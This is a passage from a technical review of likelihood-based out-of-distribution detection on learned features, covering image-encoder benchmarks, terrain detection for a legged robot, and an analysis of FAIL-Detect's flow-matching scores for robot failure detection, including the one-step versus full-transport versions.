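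Other encoders give quite different results on the same pair. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) reached 96.1% by fitting Glow to the features of a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained to classify CIFAR-10 itself. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) got 93.3% from a diffusion model on similar features. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) trained diffusion models on features from three general-purpose encoders. The AUROC was about 98% with CLIP, which was trained to match images to captions, 86% with DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels, and 76% with the classifier ResNet-50.

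### ImageNet as the normal data

In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison with ImageNet as the normal data. The unfamiliar images came from OpenImage-O (varied photographs), Textures, iNaturalist (plants and animals) and ImageNet-O, the closest of the four to ImageNet. For each encoder, they trained a diffusion model on the vectors of normal images, then solved the equivalent continuous flow to obtain log-likelihoods.

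They compared these with two scores that need neither labels nor a density model. KNN is the distance from a vector to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Residual is the length of the part of a vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the four collections.

| Encoder | Network and training | Numbers per vector | Likelihood | KNN | Residual |
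|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | transformer, labels | 768 | 95.18 | 92.51 | 92.93 |
| DINOv2 | transformer, no labels | 768 | 93.16 | 93.10 | 92.19 |
| Swin | transformer, labels | 1,024 | 91.58 | 92.16 | 92.88 |
| DINO | transformer, no labels | 768 | 87.18 | 87.31 | 90.02 |
| ResNet-50d | convolutional, labels | 2,048 | 83.22 | 89.70 | 87.01 |
| DeiT | transformer, labels | 768 | 82.93 | 85.53 | 84.15 |
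| RepVGG | convolutional, labels | 2,560 | 82.01 | 87.80 | 84.19 |
| BiT | convolutional, labels | 2,048 | 81.72 | 85.16 | 84.14 |
| MAE | transformer, no labels | 768 | 63.76 | 66.56 | 65.48 |

The likelihood's AUROC varies by 31 points across encoders, while the three methods never differ by more than 6.5 points on the same encoder. Ding and colleagues suggest that the convolutional encoders do worse because their longer vectors need a larger density model. That can't be the whole explanation, since DeiT and ViT have the same architecture and vector length but are 12 points apart. How an encoder was trained evidently matters a lot.

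On features from MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of pictures, the likelihood had an AUROC of 89.1% for textures but 41.4% for iNaturalist. The distance methods KNN and Residual also fell below chance on iNaturalist, at 48.0% and 42.5%. Neither fits a density or has a volume term, so the encoder is probably the cause, because it places many plants and animals at least as close to the training vectors as it places new ImageNet pictures. Filling in patches rewards features that capture texture and colour, which may be why textures were easier to detect than unfamiliar species.

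Detection also depends on what kind of images the encoder was trained on. In a test on microscope images of tissue, Ding and colleagues treated images without tumours as normal and tried to detect those with tumours. The likelihood scored 89.4% on features from Uni, an encoder trained on pathology images, but 61.3% on features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. KNN and Residual scored within a percentage point of the likelihood on both sets of features.

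If the encoder is a classifier, the density model can use its predictions. Ding and colleagues trained a version that estimates the density of a vector given its class, and at test time they gave it the classifier's predicted class. The average on ViT rose from 95.18% to 96.35%, just above the best of nine rival methods that use label information. On the five other supervised encoders, the gain was between 0.4 and 1.3 points. Järve and colleagues found that conditioning on the class had almost no effect for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and lowered scores by two to four points for a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

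### When the density model is at fault

Järve and colleagues got their weakest likelihood results on that 200-class subset, ImageNet-200. With a ResNet-18 encoder, their diffusion model's likelihood had an AUROC of 52.2% on unfamiliar images similar to ImageNet and 63.8% on less similar ones. KNN reached 81.6% and 93.2% on the same features, so the features contained the information needed to detect unfamiliar images. Even a Gaussian with a separate variance for each feature, which takes under a minute to fit, did better than the diffusion model, at 70.9% and 77.2%. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes.

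Järve and colleagues also tried the noise-space score, which raised the two ImageNet-200 results to 59.1% and 71.1%. It improved the CIFAR-10 results by one or two points but did slightly worse than the full likelihood on CIFAR-100. In one training run, the noise-space score had begun to separate unfamiliar vectors from familiar ones after 59 epochs, while the full likelihood still could not. They attribute this to diffusion models learning the noisiest stages first. The full likelihood adds up the divergence along the whole path, including the low-noise stages that the model learns last, so incomplete training should make it less reliable than the noise-space score.

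Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, asked how much a sophisticated density model adds at all. Their simple detector was the Mahalanobis distance,

$$S(x) = (x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training vectors. This is the noise-space score of a linear flow, $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$. The flow's volume term is constant, so the log-likelihood gives the same ranking. Their other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model and measures how steeply the log-density slopes and curves around a vector.

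Across 59 pairings of encoders and tasks, covering both images and text, either detector could do better when the encoder was weak. With the largest encoders, both did well and differed negligibly. In a test with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, larger encoders spread out the normal vectors but moved the unfamiliar ones even farther from the mean. A perfect density model fails in the opposite arrangement, where the unfamiliar data lie inside the normal data.

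### Longer training and feature length

Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models on DINOv2 features with randomly chosen depths, learning rates and training times. They report that the models that gave held-out normal vectors a higher likelihood also detected unfamiliar images better. Cook and colleagues found nearly the reverse with a Glow model on CIFAR-10 features, whose AUROC against house numbers fell from 96.1% after the first epoch to 84.4% after a thousand.

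During that training, the likelihood of the house numbers rose along with the normal data's. Part of the later decline in AUROC was due to overfitting, since the gap between the likelihoods of training and held-out vectors widened. But the AUROC peaked long before the held-out likelihood began to fall, so stopping at the best held-out likelihood would have been far too late. Cook and colleagues therefore trained for a single epoch in their main tests. The choice of flow mattered less, and a better density estimator was not always a better detector. Against CIFAR-100, a Residual Flow scored 80.3%, while the simpler RealNVP scored 86.3%.

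The two experiments differ in the encoder, the model and the amount of data, so it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. One possible cause is that Cook and colleagues divided every vector by its length, which puts all the vectors on the surface of a sphere. That surface has no volume, so a flow can keep raising the density near it almost indefinitely. This raises the density of every vector on the surface, whether or not it resembles the training data.

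They divided by length because in a classifier the length mostly reflects confidence. The network computes its class scores as $W^{T}x = \|x\|\,(W^{T}\hat{x})$, where $\hat{x}$ is the vector scaled to length one. A very clear picture of a cat can have an unusually long vector, and a flow may then give it a low density even though the cat looks familiar. With ResNet-50 features and ImageNet as the normal data, scaling raised the AUROC for iNaturalist from 49.8% to 81.8% and for textures from 87.0% to 98.2%. With a Swin transformer, it raised the AUROC on two collections and lowered it by up to 2.5 points on two others. Length is therefore sometimes useful, and discarding it means choosing not to count differences in length as anomalies.

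Cook and colleagues also repeated the ImageNet-against-Textures test with 80 pretrained classifiers. Detection tended to work better when the embeddings of same-class images were more tightly clustered (correlation with AUROC of 0.72). This clustering had almost no correlation with classification accuracy (−0.02), so accuracy at the original task is a poor guide to how well an encoder will work with a density model.

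### Changes that an encoder ignores

An encoder can work very well for detecting one kind of anomaly and barely better than chance for another. Bhuyan's diffusion models used CIFAR-10 as normal data and were tested on anomalies that included CIFAR-100, which has similar categories, and corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. With DINOv2 features, the AUROC was 96% for CIFAR-100 and 57% for the corrupted pictures. With ResNet-50 features, it was 77% and 98%. DINOv2's training makes its features insensitive to corruption, which helps when the goal is to recognise objects in poor pictures.

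Bhuyan could predict the results on corrupted pictures using only normal data. He blurred normal pictures, added noise, and measured how far the average log-likelihood dropped. The drop was 81 or 93 on DINOv2 features, depending on how he had scaled them, and 691 or 4,171 on ResNet-50 features. Ranking his six models by this drop gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC on the corrupted pictures. The agreement is less surprising because the probe used much the same kind of damage as the test. An engineer could easily apply the idea to robots by editing the nut out of recorded camera images, running them through the policy's encoder, and checking whether the anomaly score changes.

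### What tabular data say about dimension

Kim and colleagues found little inversion in their tabular study, and they attribute this to low dimension and weak correlation between features. Their flow's AUROC was below 60% on only five of the 47 datasets. To test the role of dimension, they compressed images into a chosen number of roughly independent components and trained RealNVP on those. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, the AUROC rose from 8.4% with 1,024 components to 34.9% with 30. With celebrity faces as the normal data, it rose from 12.1% to 47.1%. Fewer dimensions made the inversion milder, but even with 30 components the AUROC did not rise above chance for any of the three pairs they tested in this direction.

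To measure correlation between features, Kim and colleagues divided each dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of features. Strongly correlated features give a small ratio. The ratio was about 0.4% for CIFAR-10 pixels and between 39% and 81% for four tabular datasets. For 512-dimensional embeddings of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, they estimated intrinsic dimensions of 23 and 18, which give ratios of 4.5% and 3.5%. They attribute the fact that embeddings work well to this increase over pixels. But these ratios are still much closer to that of pixels than to those of tabular data, so correct ordering can hardly require weak correlation.

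Their flow beat six other deep detectors on nine of ten benchmarks made from image and text embeddings. Its AUROC ranged from 95.3% on CIFAR-10 features to 50.1% on features of film reviews, with 58.4% on SVHN features. The other detectors reached at most 57.7% on SVHN and 54.0% on the reviews, which again suggests that the encoder had lost the information needed for detection.

One of their synthetic experiments is more worrying for robots. They trained flows on 10,000 samples from a Gaussian and tested them on a second Gaussian with the same spread but a different centre. The two have equal entropy, so a perfect model would on average give the unfamiliar samples a lower density. But the flows' AUROC fell towards 50% as the dimension grew. For well-separated Gaussians and a flow with a constant volume term, the decline came between 1,000 and 5,000 dimensions. For closer Gaussians, it began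 at 50 dimensions. Kim and colleagues did not see this decline on real data, and it disappeared when they replaced the ReLU-like activation function inside the flow with a hyperbolic tangent, so it may come from the network's design rather than from high dimensionality itself.

### Terrain that a legged robot has crossed

Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter (2020), in *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, applied a flow to learned features for robot walking rather than manipulation. They steered the four-legged robot ANYmal through a park, a forest and farmland for about two and a half hours. Software then located the robot's footholds in the camera images and cut out 10,000 small patches of ground that had held its weight. The researchers had no training examples of dangerous ground.

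They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patch into a short vector and reconstructs the patch from it. They then kept the compressing half as the encoder and fitted a flow, RealNVP, to its vectors. They tested on about 500 unsafe patches that they had labelled by hand at a search-and-rescue training site. With colour, depth and surface slope as inputs, the flow reached an AUROC of 95.1%, only slightly above the 94.5% from the autoencoder's own reconstruction error. With colour and depth alone, the flow reached 84.6%, compared with 63.9% for the reconstruction error.

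These results depended on leaving the encoder fixed. When Wellhausen and colleagues trained the encoder further along with the flow, the AUROC fell from 95.1% to 50.4% with the best inputs and from 81.4% to 31.1% with depth alone, though it rose from 64.3% to 76.2% with colour alone. Joint training gave a lower training loss even though detection was worse. Wellhausen and colleagues think the encoder learned to ignore some of its inputs because it is easier to assign high probability to simpler features.

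An encoder trained jointly with a flow can raise the likelihood just by shrinking its outputs. If it halves all $d$ outputs and the flow adapts, the change-of-variables rule implies that every density grows by a factor of $2^d$. With 128 features, this adds about 89 nats to the log-likelihood without adding any information about terrain. Fitting the flow after the encoder has finished training, as in FAIL-Detect, removes this incentive.

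Despite a good AUROC, the threshold was difficult to choose. With colour and depth as inputs, a threshold that accepted 5% of the unsafe patches accepted only 43% of the safe ones. The detector also rejected tall grass and reflections on wet ground, which were absent from the training data. Adding patches from other weather improved the results. At this strict threshold, data recorded in rain or at twilight helped more than extra sunny data, even for a test in sunshine, so variety in the normal data seems to matter more than quantity.

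### When density gives the right order

Järve and colleagues derive a condition under which ranking by density is the best possible method. Let $p_I$ be the density of normal inputs and $p_O$ that of anomalies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no score has a higher detection rate at any given false alarm rate than the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}.$$

If the anomalies are spread uniformly over the region where normal inputs occur, $p_O$ is constant there and $r(x)$ is proportional to $1/p_I(x)$. Ranking inputs from low to high density is then the same as ranking them from high to low $r$, and no other ranking can do better. Whether the anomalies are uniform depends on the coordinates, as density does.

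Robot failures are unlikely to satisfy this condition, because they begin in ordinary states and a policy tends to fail in a few characteristic ways. Suppose one arm pose accounts for 2% of the frames in successful rollouts and 20% in failed ones, because the robot often stalls there. Another pose accounts for 0.5% of the frames in both. The ratio of failed to successful frequency is 10 for the first pose and 1 for the second, so the best detector would give the first a higher failure score. A density model would give the second a higher score because it is rarer in successful rollouts, even if the model's densities were exactly right.

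Density can work well without uniformity, as most of the image results above show. If anomalies fall where normal vectors almost never do, $r$ is large there whatever the exact shape of $p_O$. Barkley and colleagues observed this with large encoders. It requires an encoder that responds to the anomaly and a density model that has learned where the normal vectors end.

### From image encoders to policy embeddings

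A policy's encoder is trained to predict the next action, so it may not represent the object whose loss makes the attempt fail. If the nut was in the gripper every time a demonstrator lifted the arm, the arm's position alone may be enough to predict the lifting motion, in which case representing the nut would do little to reduce the training loss. A rollout where the robot drops the nut could then produce almost the same embedding as one where it holds on. Policy embeddings may also lack the class clusters that helped Cook and colleagues, since actions usually vary continuously. None of the image experiments tested an encoder trained by behaviour cloning, so their high AUROCs show that the density models can work well with good features, but can't be used to predict performance on robots.

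Judging by Bhuyan's results, combining image features with joint and gripper readings may also make detection worse. He trained one diffusion model on the features of all three encoders together, 3,328 numbers. With layers scaled as in the separate models, it reached only 79.9% against SVHN, 61.7% against CIFAR-100 and 63.1% on corrupted pictures. Doubling the width brought it to at least 90%, but the model then had 647 million parameters, against 285 million for all six separate models. The separate models did better still, with at least 94% on all four of his tests, when Bhuyan converted each one's score into a p-value (the share of normal inputs that look at least as unusual) and used the smallest.

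Separate models would be risky for a robot, however, because only a model of the joint distribution can detect an abnormal combination of inputs that are each normal on their own. For example, a closed gripper is normal, and so is a picture of a nut lying on the table, but the two together may mean that the robot has missed its grasp.

A joint model has its own weakness, because it can miss a failure that changes only a few of an embedding's many numbers. If an ideal flow turns successful embeddings into standard Gaussian noise, and a failure shifts one noise coordinate to five standard deviations, half the squared length of the noise vector rises by about 12 nats. Among successful embeddings, this quantity has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$, which is 11.7 for the 274 numbers of the nut task and 58 for the 6,732 of the spill-cleaning robot. The AUROC would be roughly 77% for the nut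 task and 56% for the spill-cleaning robot, so even an error-free flow would barely detect the shift in the larger embedding.

Demonstrations are also a small and repetitive sample. ImageNet has more than a million separate photographs, while neighbouring frames of a demonstration are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames contain far less information than 10,000 independent pictures. A policy embedding may be closer in size and correlations to genetic data than to the 47 tables Kim and colleagues used. They excluded genetic data as too high-dimensional and too correlated for standard methods without preprocessing.

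A flow fitted to demonstrations with so little variety will stretch space strongly along directions where they hardly differ. A slightly different camera angle or table position can then give a successful rollout a very high anomaly score. If such rollouts are in the calibration set, they raise the threshold, and real failures can score below it even without likelihood inversion.

A nearest-neighbour search on the same embeddings is an easy way to check why a detector misses failures. If the search finds them, as KNN did on ImageNet-200, the density model is probably the cause. If it misses them too, as on MAE features, a better flow will probably not help, and the engineers need different features.

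## FAIL-Detect: two scores from one flow

FAIL-Detect, developed at the Toyota Research Institute, works in two stages. The first turns each embedding into an anomaly score, and the second compares that score with the time-varying conformal band. Xu and colleagues tried several scores. Two of them, lopO (also spelled logpO in the paper) and logpZO, come from the same kind of continuous flow.

The flow carries an embedding $O$ from $s = 0$ to Gaussian noise at $s = 1$. It follows a velocity network $f$, trained by flow matching on the demonstrations. If $Z(O)$ is the end of the path and $d$ is the number of dimensions, the two scores are

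$$\text{lopO} = -\log p(O) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|Z(O)\|^2 + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot f(O_s,s)\,ds, \qquad \text{logpZO} = \|Z(O)\|^2,$$

where $O_s$ is the point that the path has reached at time $s$. Here lopO is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so that a higher value means a more anomalous embedding under both scores. The integral is the volume term, which logpZO leaves out.

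The flow network has the same architecture as the policy network. In simulation, it is a quarter of the policy's size and trains for 500 epochs. On the real robots, it is as large as the policy and trains for 2,000 epochs. Neither score uses the policy's proposed action.

### Dropping the volume term

Xu and colleagues prefer logpZO because the divergence integral is hard to estimate for embeddings of 274 to 6,732 numbers. Estimating it with random vectors takes less compute, but a Gaussian example shows how noisy that estimate can be.

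Suppose 200 of the 274 directions in the nut embedding have a standard deviation of 0.01 across the demonstrations, and the other 74 have a standard deviation of 1. The true volume term is $200 \times \log 100 \approx 921$ nats. An estimate from one Gaussian random vector, kept fixed along the path, has a standard deviation of about 92 nats. The rest of the log-likelihood varies by only about 12 nats among successful embeddings, so if every embedding gets a fresh random vector, the estimation noise is much larger than the real differences. Averaging over 100 random vectors reduces the noise to 9 nats, but the exact calculation needs less than three times as much computation, with about 274 evaluations per solver step. The paper's reason therefore holds for the larger embeddings. For the nut task, an exact lopO is slow but feasible, at least when the robot isn't waiting for the answer.

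Leaving out the volume term also changes what the score measures. This is easiest to see in one dimension, where a flow preserves the order of its inputs, so it must map each input to the noise value with the same share of probability below it.

In the first example, dropping the term helps. The normal data follow a standard Gaussian, but the model wrongly places 0.1% of its probability in a very thin band around $x = 4$, with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The density at the centre of that band is ten times the density at $x = 0$, the most ordinary input, so lopO rates the centre of the band as safer. This is a small likelihood inversion. About 99.95% of the model's probability lies below $x = 4$, so the flow sends that point to $z = 3.27$. Its logpZO is 10.7, compared with an average of 1 for normal inputs, so the detector has a good chance of flagging it.

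Now let $x$ be the opening of a gripper that was either open or closed throughout the demonstrations. Half the values cluster around $-1$ and half around $+1$, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A gripper stuck halfway, at $x = 0$, has a log-density of −48.6, compared with 0.69 at either usual position, so lopO detects it easily. But exactly half of the probability lies below zero, so the flow maps the stuck gripper to $z = 0$, which has the lowest possible noise-space score. The two usual positions map to $z = \pm 0.67$ and score 0.45, so logpZO rates the stuck gripper as safer than a correctly opened or closed one. logpZO omits the volume term, which is −47.7 at $x = 0$ because the flow compresses the empty gap to almost nothing.

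In a full embedding, the stuck gripper adds nothing to logpZO, but the other coordinates still contribute, and a dropped nut may change some of them. For an accurate flow, successful nut embeddings score about 274, with a standard deviation of 23. If the flow maps an entire embedding close to the origin, its score is near zero, which would be very unusual for a success. But FAIL-Detect raises an alarm only when a score is too high, so it treats such an embedding as the safest.

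In more than one dimension, the data distribution determines the log-likelihood but not the noise-space score. Many different maps turn the same data into the same Gaussian noise, and they can place a given embedding at different distances from the origin. Two flows can therefore assign the same density to every embedding but differ in which embedding scores as most anomalous. Flow matching with randomly paired data and noise has one ideal map, so logpZO is well defined for that method, but pairing them differently could change the ranking.

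### One step from data to noise

Everything so far assumes that $Z(O)$ is the true end of the path. The main text of FAIL-Detect defines it this way, by integrating the velocity over the whole interval. Appendix A, which explains logpZO step by step, instead makes a single prediction:

$$Z_O = O + f(O, 0).$$

According to the appendix, the result for a familiar embedding is close to a sample from a standard Gaussian. But the training loss implies a quite different result. The following derivation is not in the paper but uses only its definitions.

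Training pairs each embedding $O$ with an independent noise vector $Z$. At the point $O + s(Z - O)$, the network learns to predict $Z - O$. When $s = 0$, that point is $O$ itself, which carries no information about which noise vector was drawn. Since $Z$ has mean zero and an average squared length of $d$, the expected loss for a given embedding is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\,\big\|f(O,0) - (Z - O)\big\|^2 = \big\|f(O,0) + O\big\|^2 + d.$$

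The network can reduce only the first term on the right, which reaches zero when $f(O,0) = -O$. Substituting this into the appendix's formula gives $Z_O = 0$. A perfectly trained network therefore assigns the score zero to every embedding, whether common or rare. (Strictly, this holds wherever the training distribution has some density, because the loss doesn't constrain the network anywhere else.) What remains in practice is

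$$\|Z_O\|^2 = \|f(O,0) - (-O)\|^2,$$

the squared distance between the network's output and the correct output. The one-step score measures network error, not density.

The same thing happens to lopO if it is computed with one integration step. The divergence of $-O$ is $-d$ everywhere, so a perfect network gives every embedding the same estimated log-likelihood.

The derivation applies the averaging rule of flow matching at $s = 0$. Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026), in *When One Step Is Enough*, note that a single step is exact only if the flow is straight. When the data vary and the noise is drawn independently, a correct flow can't be straight. Even if the embeddings already followed a standard Gaussian and needed no transport, the ideal path would shrink each one to 71% of its length at the halfway point and then stretch it back. A single step would instead follow the initial direction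 and shrink each embedding to zero.

### How many steps are enough

For one-dimensional data from $N(0, \sigma^2)$, the ideal velocity has a simple formula,

$$f(x,s) = \frac{s - (1-s)\sigma^2}{(1-s)^2\sigma^2 + s^2}\,x,$$

and the exact path ends at $x/\sigma$. Take data from $N(0,4)$ and an input of 6, which is three standard deviations from the mean. Exact transport gives 3. The Euler method, the simplest solver, holds the velocity constant during each step. Its first velocity is $f(6,0) = -6$, so one step ends at 0.

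A fourth-order Runge–Kutta step evaluates the velocity four times and takes a weighted average. Here the four values are −6, −3.6, −5.04 and 0.96. The middle two count double, so the average is −3.72 and the step ends at 2.28. This endpoint is still too low, but it does depend on the input.

The table also covers a second case, where the data have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the input is 0.05, five standard deviations from the mean. All the values use the ideal velocity, so the solver is the only source of error.

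| Solver | Velocity evaluations | Input 6, data SD 2 | Input 0.05, data SD 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transport | – | 3 | 5 |
| Euler, 1 step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Runge–Kutta, 1 step | 4 | 2.28 | 0.14 |
| Euler, 10 steps | 10 | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Euler, 100 steps | 100 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

Ten Euler steps give a tolerable answer in the wide direction but a useless one in the narrow direction. There, the factor in front of $x$ rises from −1 at $s = 0$ to 50 at $s = 0.01$. Along the exact path, the deviation grows tenfold by $s = 0.1$, but the first Euler step uses only the factor at $s = 0$, so it shrinks the deviation by a tenth.

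This can rank an anomaly below an ordinary input. After ten Euler steps, the anomaly five standard deviations out in the narrow direction lies 0.45 from the origin, while an ordinary input one standard deviation out in the wide direction lies 0.86 from it. Policy embeddings probably have many narrow directions, so a detector with a coarse solver could miss failures that it would catch with an exact one. The coarse solver could also prevent some of the false alarms that a slightly shifted camera causes.

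Other papers report different numbers of steps needed to estimate a density, presumably because their data differ. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests 3 to 50 Euler steps for a flow that imitates recorded behaviour, and reports that about ten are enough for the density estimates it uses. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) found that the Euler method overestimated the likelihood on synthetic curves, while the other solvers agreed closely. With the midpoint method, which evaluates the velocity twice per step, the values levelled off only after 60 steps. The Euler method also overestimates the likelihood in the example above, where ten steps give a log-likelihood of −5.05 for the input of 6 and the true value is −6.11.

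An adaptive solver determines the number of steps as it runs. *ENFR* (2026), a method for comparing simulation models, computes its flow densities with an adaptive solver called dopri5, which takes shorter steps where the velocity changes quickly. This suits narrow directions, but computing time then varies between embeddings, which is awkward for a monitor that must keep pace with a robot.

### Why one step can work for a policy

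Taking one step is reasonable in robotics, because many policies generate their actions by flow matching and can do so in one step with little loss. Sujit and colleagues tested six such policies that act on camera images and written instructions, along with a smaller baseline. They ran each with its usual four to ten steps and then with one. In 23 of 36 comparisons in simulation, performance was equivalent within a small margin chosen in advance. Several steps did better in four comparisons, one step did better in two, and seven were inconclusive. The cases where one step did worse were mostly among the smaller models. On one set of long tasks, the baseline's success rate fell from 68.4% to 53.8% with one step.

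A policy and a detector use flows in opposite directions. A policy starts from noise and moves towards an action, so by the same averaging rule, a single ideal step lands on the average action for the current observation. That average is a good action if the demonstrators all did roughly the same thing in that situation. Sujit and colleagues found that one-step actions are less diverse, as expected of an average. A detector starts from the embedding and moves towards noise, so a single ideal step lands on the average noise vector, which is zero for every embedding.

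A fast version of the full score is still possible. Engineers could run the flow accurately on the demonstration embeddings, store each embedding with its endpoint $Z(O)$, and train a second network to predict the endpoint directly. The target would be a fixed function of the embedding instead of a random draw, so the averaging problem would disappear. Robotics researchers already compress multi-step policies into one-step policies in a similar way. The second network's predictions for unfamiliar embeddings would still be extrapolations.

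### What network error can detect

A score that is zero for a perfect network can still be useful, because real networks are imperfect and their errors tend to grow on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately build a detector on this principle in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*. They train a network $f$ to output $-x$ for normal inputs $x$, and use $\|f(x) + x\|$ as the anomaly score. One-step logpZO has the same form, but squared. In a comparison of 45 detectors on 47 tabular datasets, their detector had the best average rank by AUROC, 5.7. It needed 1.5 seconds for the largest dataset, which has 299,285 rows and 500 features.

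Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. They prove that anomalies score higher on average than normal inputs in a Gaussian model, but the proof assumes that the network's output is mismatched on anomalies, which is what they need to show. Their network has 256 units in each hidden layer, enough to represent $-x$ exactly for up to 128 features. If training found that solution, every input would score zero. The detector therefore works only if the network learns the rule well near normal data and badly elsewhere, which evidently happens often enough on the tabular datasets.

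FAIL-Detect's network has a harder learning task, since it must learn velocities for every $s$ from noisy targets. Both difficulties might help the one-step score. At $s = 0$ the network must average out the random noise vectors in its targets, and it can do this more accurately where the training data contain many similar embeddings. A simple method that averaged over $n$ nearby training pairs would leave an expected squared error of $d/n$. For the nut task that is 2.7 with 100 pairs and 27 with 10, so the error would be larger where demonstrations are sparse. This is only a rough guide, because a neural network doesn't average so locally and is trained with fresh noise in every epoch.

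The other possible source of useful error is the rapid change of velocity near $s = 0$. Training draws $s$ from the whole interval, so values very close to zero are rare. In a narrow direction, the correct velocity points strongly away from the demonstrations shortly after $s = 0$. A network that can't represent this sudden change may already output some of the outward velocity at $s = 0$, which would give a high score to an embedding slightly outside the usual range. If so, the one-step score acts as a rough measure of distance from the demonstrations, and a network that represented the change more accurately would detect fewer failures.

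Römer and colleagues apply random network distillation to policy embeddings, and Xu and colleagues also test it. The method trains one network to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights, and uses the copying error as the anomaly score. The one-step score works the same way, except that the function to be copied is $-O$ instead of a random network.

### What each version can miss

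The full noise-space score misses anomalies that the flow maps near the origin, such as the stuck gripper. More training doesn't help, because the error-free flow maps the stuck gripper there too.

The one-step score misses any novel embedding for which the network still outputs $-O$. This may be common, because changing the sign of every number is about as simple a rule as a network can learn. A network that has learned this rule in general will apply it to a dropped nut or an unfamiliar towel as accurately as to a normal scene. Longer training or a larger network could therefore make the detector worse even as the flow-matching loss improves. The one-step score also misses the stuck gripper. In that symmetrical example, the ideal velocity at the midpoint is zero for every $s$, so a network that interpolates smoothly between the two clusters gives the stuck gripper a score close to zero.

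Small changes in the embedding are another weak point. Li and colleagues prove that if a network's output changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input, their score changes by at most $L + 1$ times the change in its input. The proof also applies to the length of $Z_O$ in FAIL-Detect. They present this as protection against small disturbances, and it is, but it also means that a failure that barely moves the embedding can't raise the score much unless $L$ is large. Full transport can magnify such a change over many steps, by a factor of 100 in the narrow example.

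### Telling the two versions apart

The paper gives both definitions of logpZO, and its reported running times fit either. Computing the score took 0.04 seconds per time step on the nut task and 0.033 seconds on a task in which two arms pass a hammer. That is long enough for one step or several, since the baseline policy in the study by Sujit and colleagues needed 0.015 seconds with one step and 0.03 with ten, although on a different graphics processor.

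The solver setting in the code linked from Xu and colleagues' project page determines which version runs. The size of the scores also helps identify the version. With accurate transport, successful embeddings should score close to the number of dimensions, which means about 274 for the nut task and about 6,732, with a standard deviation of 116, for the spill-cleaning robot. With one step and a well-trained network, they should score far lower. The version matters for interpreting the tests because a good result with one step would be evidence that network error can reveal failures, but little evidence about whether likelihood inversion occurs in policy embeddings.

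## FAIL-Detect: what the tests found

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks from Robomimic, a public set of robot manipulation benchmarks, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot. The simulated tasks are placing a square nut on a rod (Square), dropping a can into a small bin (Can), assembling a frame from several parts (Toolhang) and passing a hammer between two arms (Transport). A fifth simulated task, simple lifting, could not be used to test failure detection because the policies never failed at it.

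Each simulated task had a normal version and an OOD version. In the OOD version, one camera jumped up by 10 cm partway through the rollout, as if somebody had bumped it. This lowered the flow-matching policy's success rate from 85% to 63% on Transport and from 77% to 53% on Toolhang.

On the real robot, the first task was to fold a red towel twice and push it to the corner of the table. The researchers either disturbed the towel after the first fold or started with a crumpled towel and a distracting object beside it. In the second, one arm had to set a fallen cup upright while the other wiped up the spill with a towel. The demonstrations for this task contained only white and grey towels, and the out-of-distribution version used a green one.

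The simulated tests used far more data than the hardware tests. In simulation, the flow-matching policy had 1,000 test rollouts per task in normal conditions and 2,000 with the shifted camera, and about 900 successes were used to set the threshold. The hardware tests used 20 to 50 rollouts per setting, with thresholds mostly set from 20 to 30 successes. The number of failures matters even more than the number of rollouts. Towel folding in normal conditions failed only twice in 50 attempts, and Xu and colleagues put both failures into a test set of 20, so missing one lowers the balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. Even the large simulated test of Can had only about 20 failures, since the policy succeeded 98% of the time.

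### Accuracy and speed

Balanced accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on hardware when the best score for each setting was picked after the tests. No single score averaged higher than that, and an engineer has to choose one before seeing the failures.

logpZO was the most consistent choice. It was among the top three in 12 of 16 simulated comparisons and first in 10. (Another version of the paper gives 11 for the top three, and both 9 and 10 for first place.) Random network distillation (RND), which measures how badly one network copies another, also made the top three 12 times but came first only four times. The 16 comparisons are less independent than they sound. They come from eight settings, each ranked once by balanced accuracy and once by weighted accuracy, and both measures use the same detection and false alarm rates.

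The main competing method was STAC, an earlier detector that samples 256 action sequences at every step and checks whether they agree with the previous step's samples. It took 1.45 seconds per time step, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO, and Xu and colleagues left it out of the hardware tests because it was too slow. Its alarms also came late. On Square in normal conditions, they came after an average of 352 steps, whereas a successful rollout took about 151 steps.

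Part of STAC's disadvantage came from the constant threshold it kept from its original design. When Xu and colleagues gave it FAIL-Detect's time-varying band instead, its weighted accuracy on Square doubled from 38% to 76% and its average detection time fell to 119 steps. On Can, its weighted accuracy fell from 31% to 22%. Because these results depend on both the score and the threshold, comparing complete detectors doesn't fully isolate the quality of their scores.

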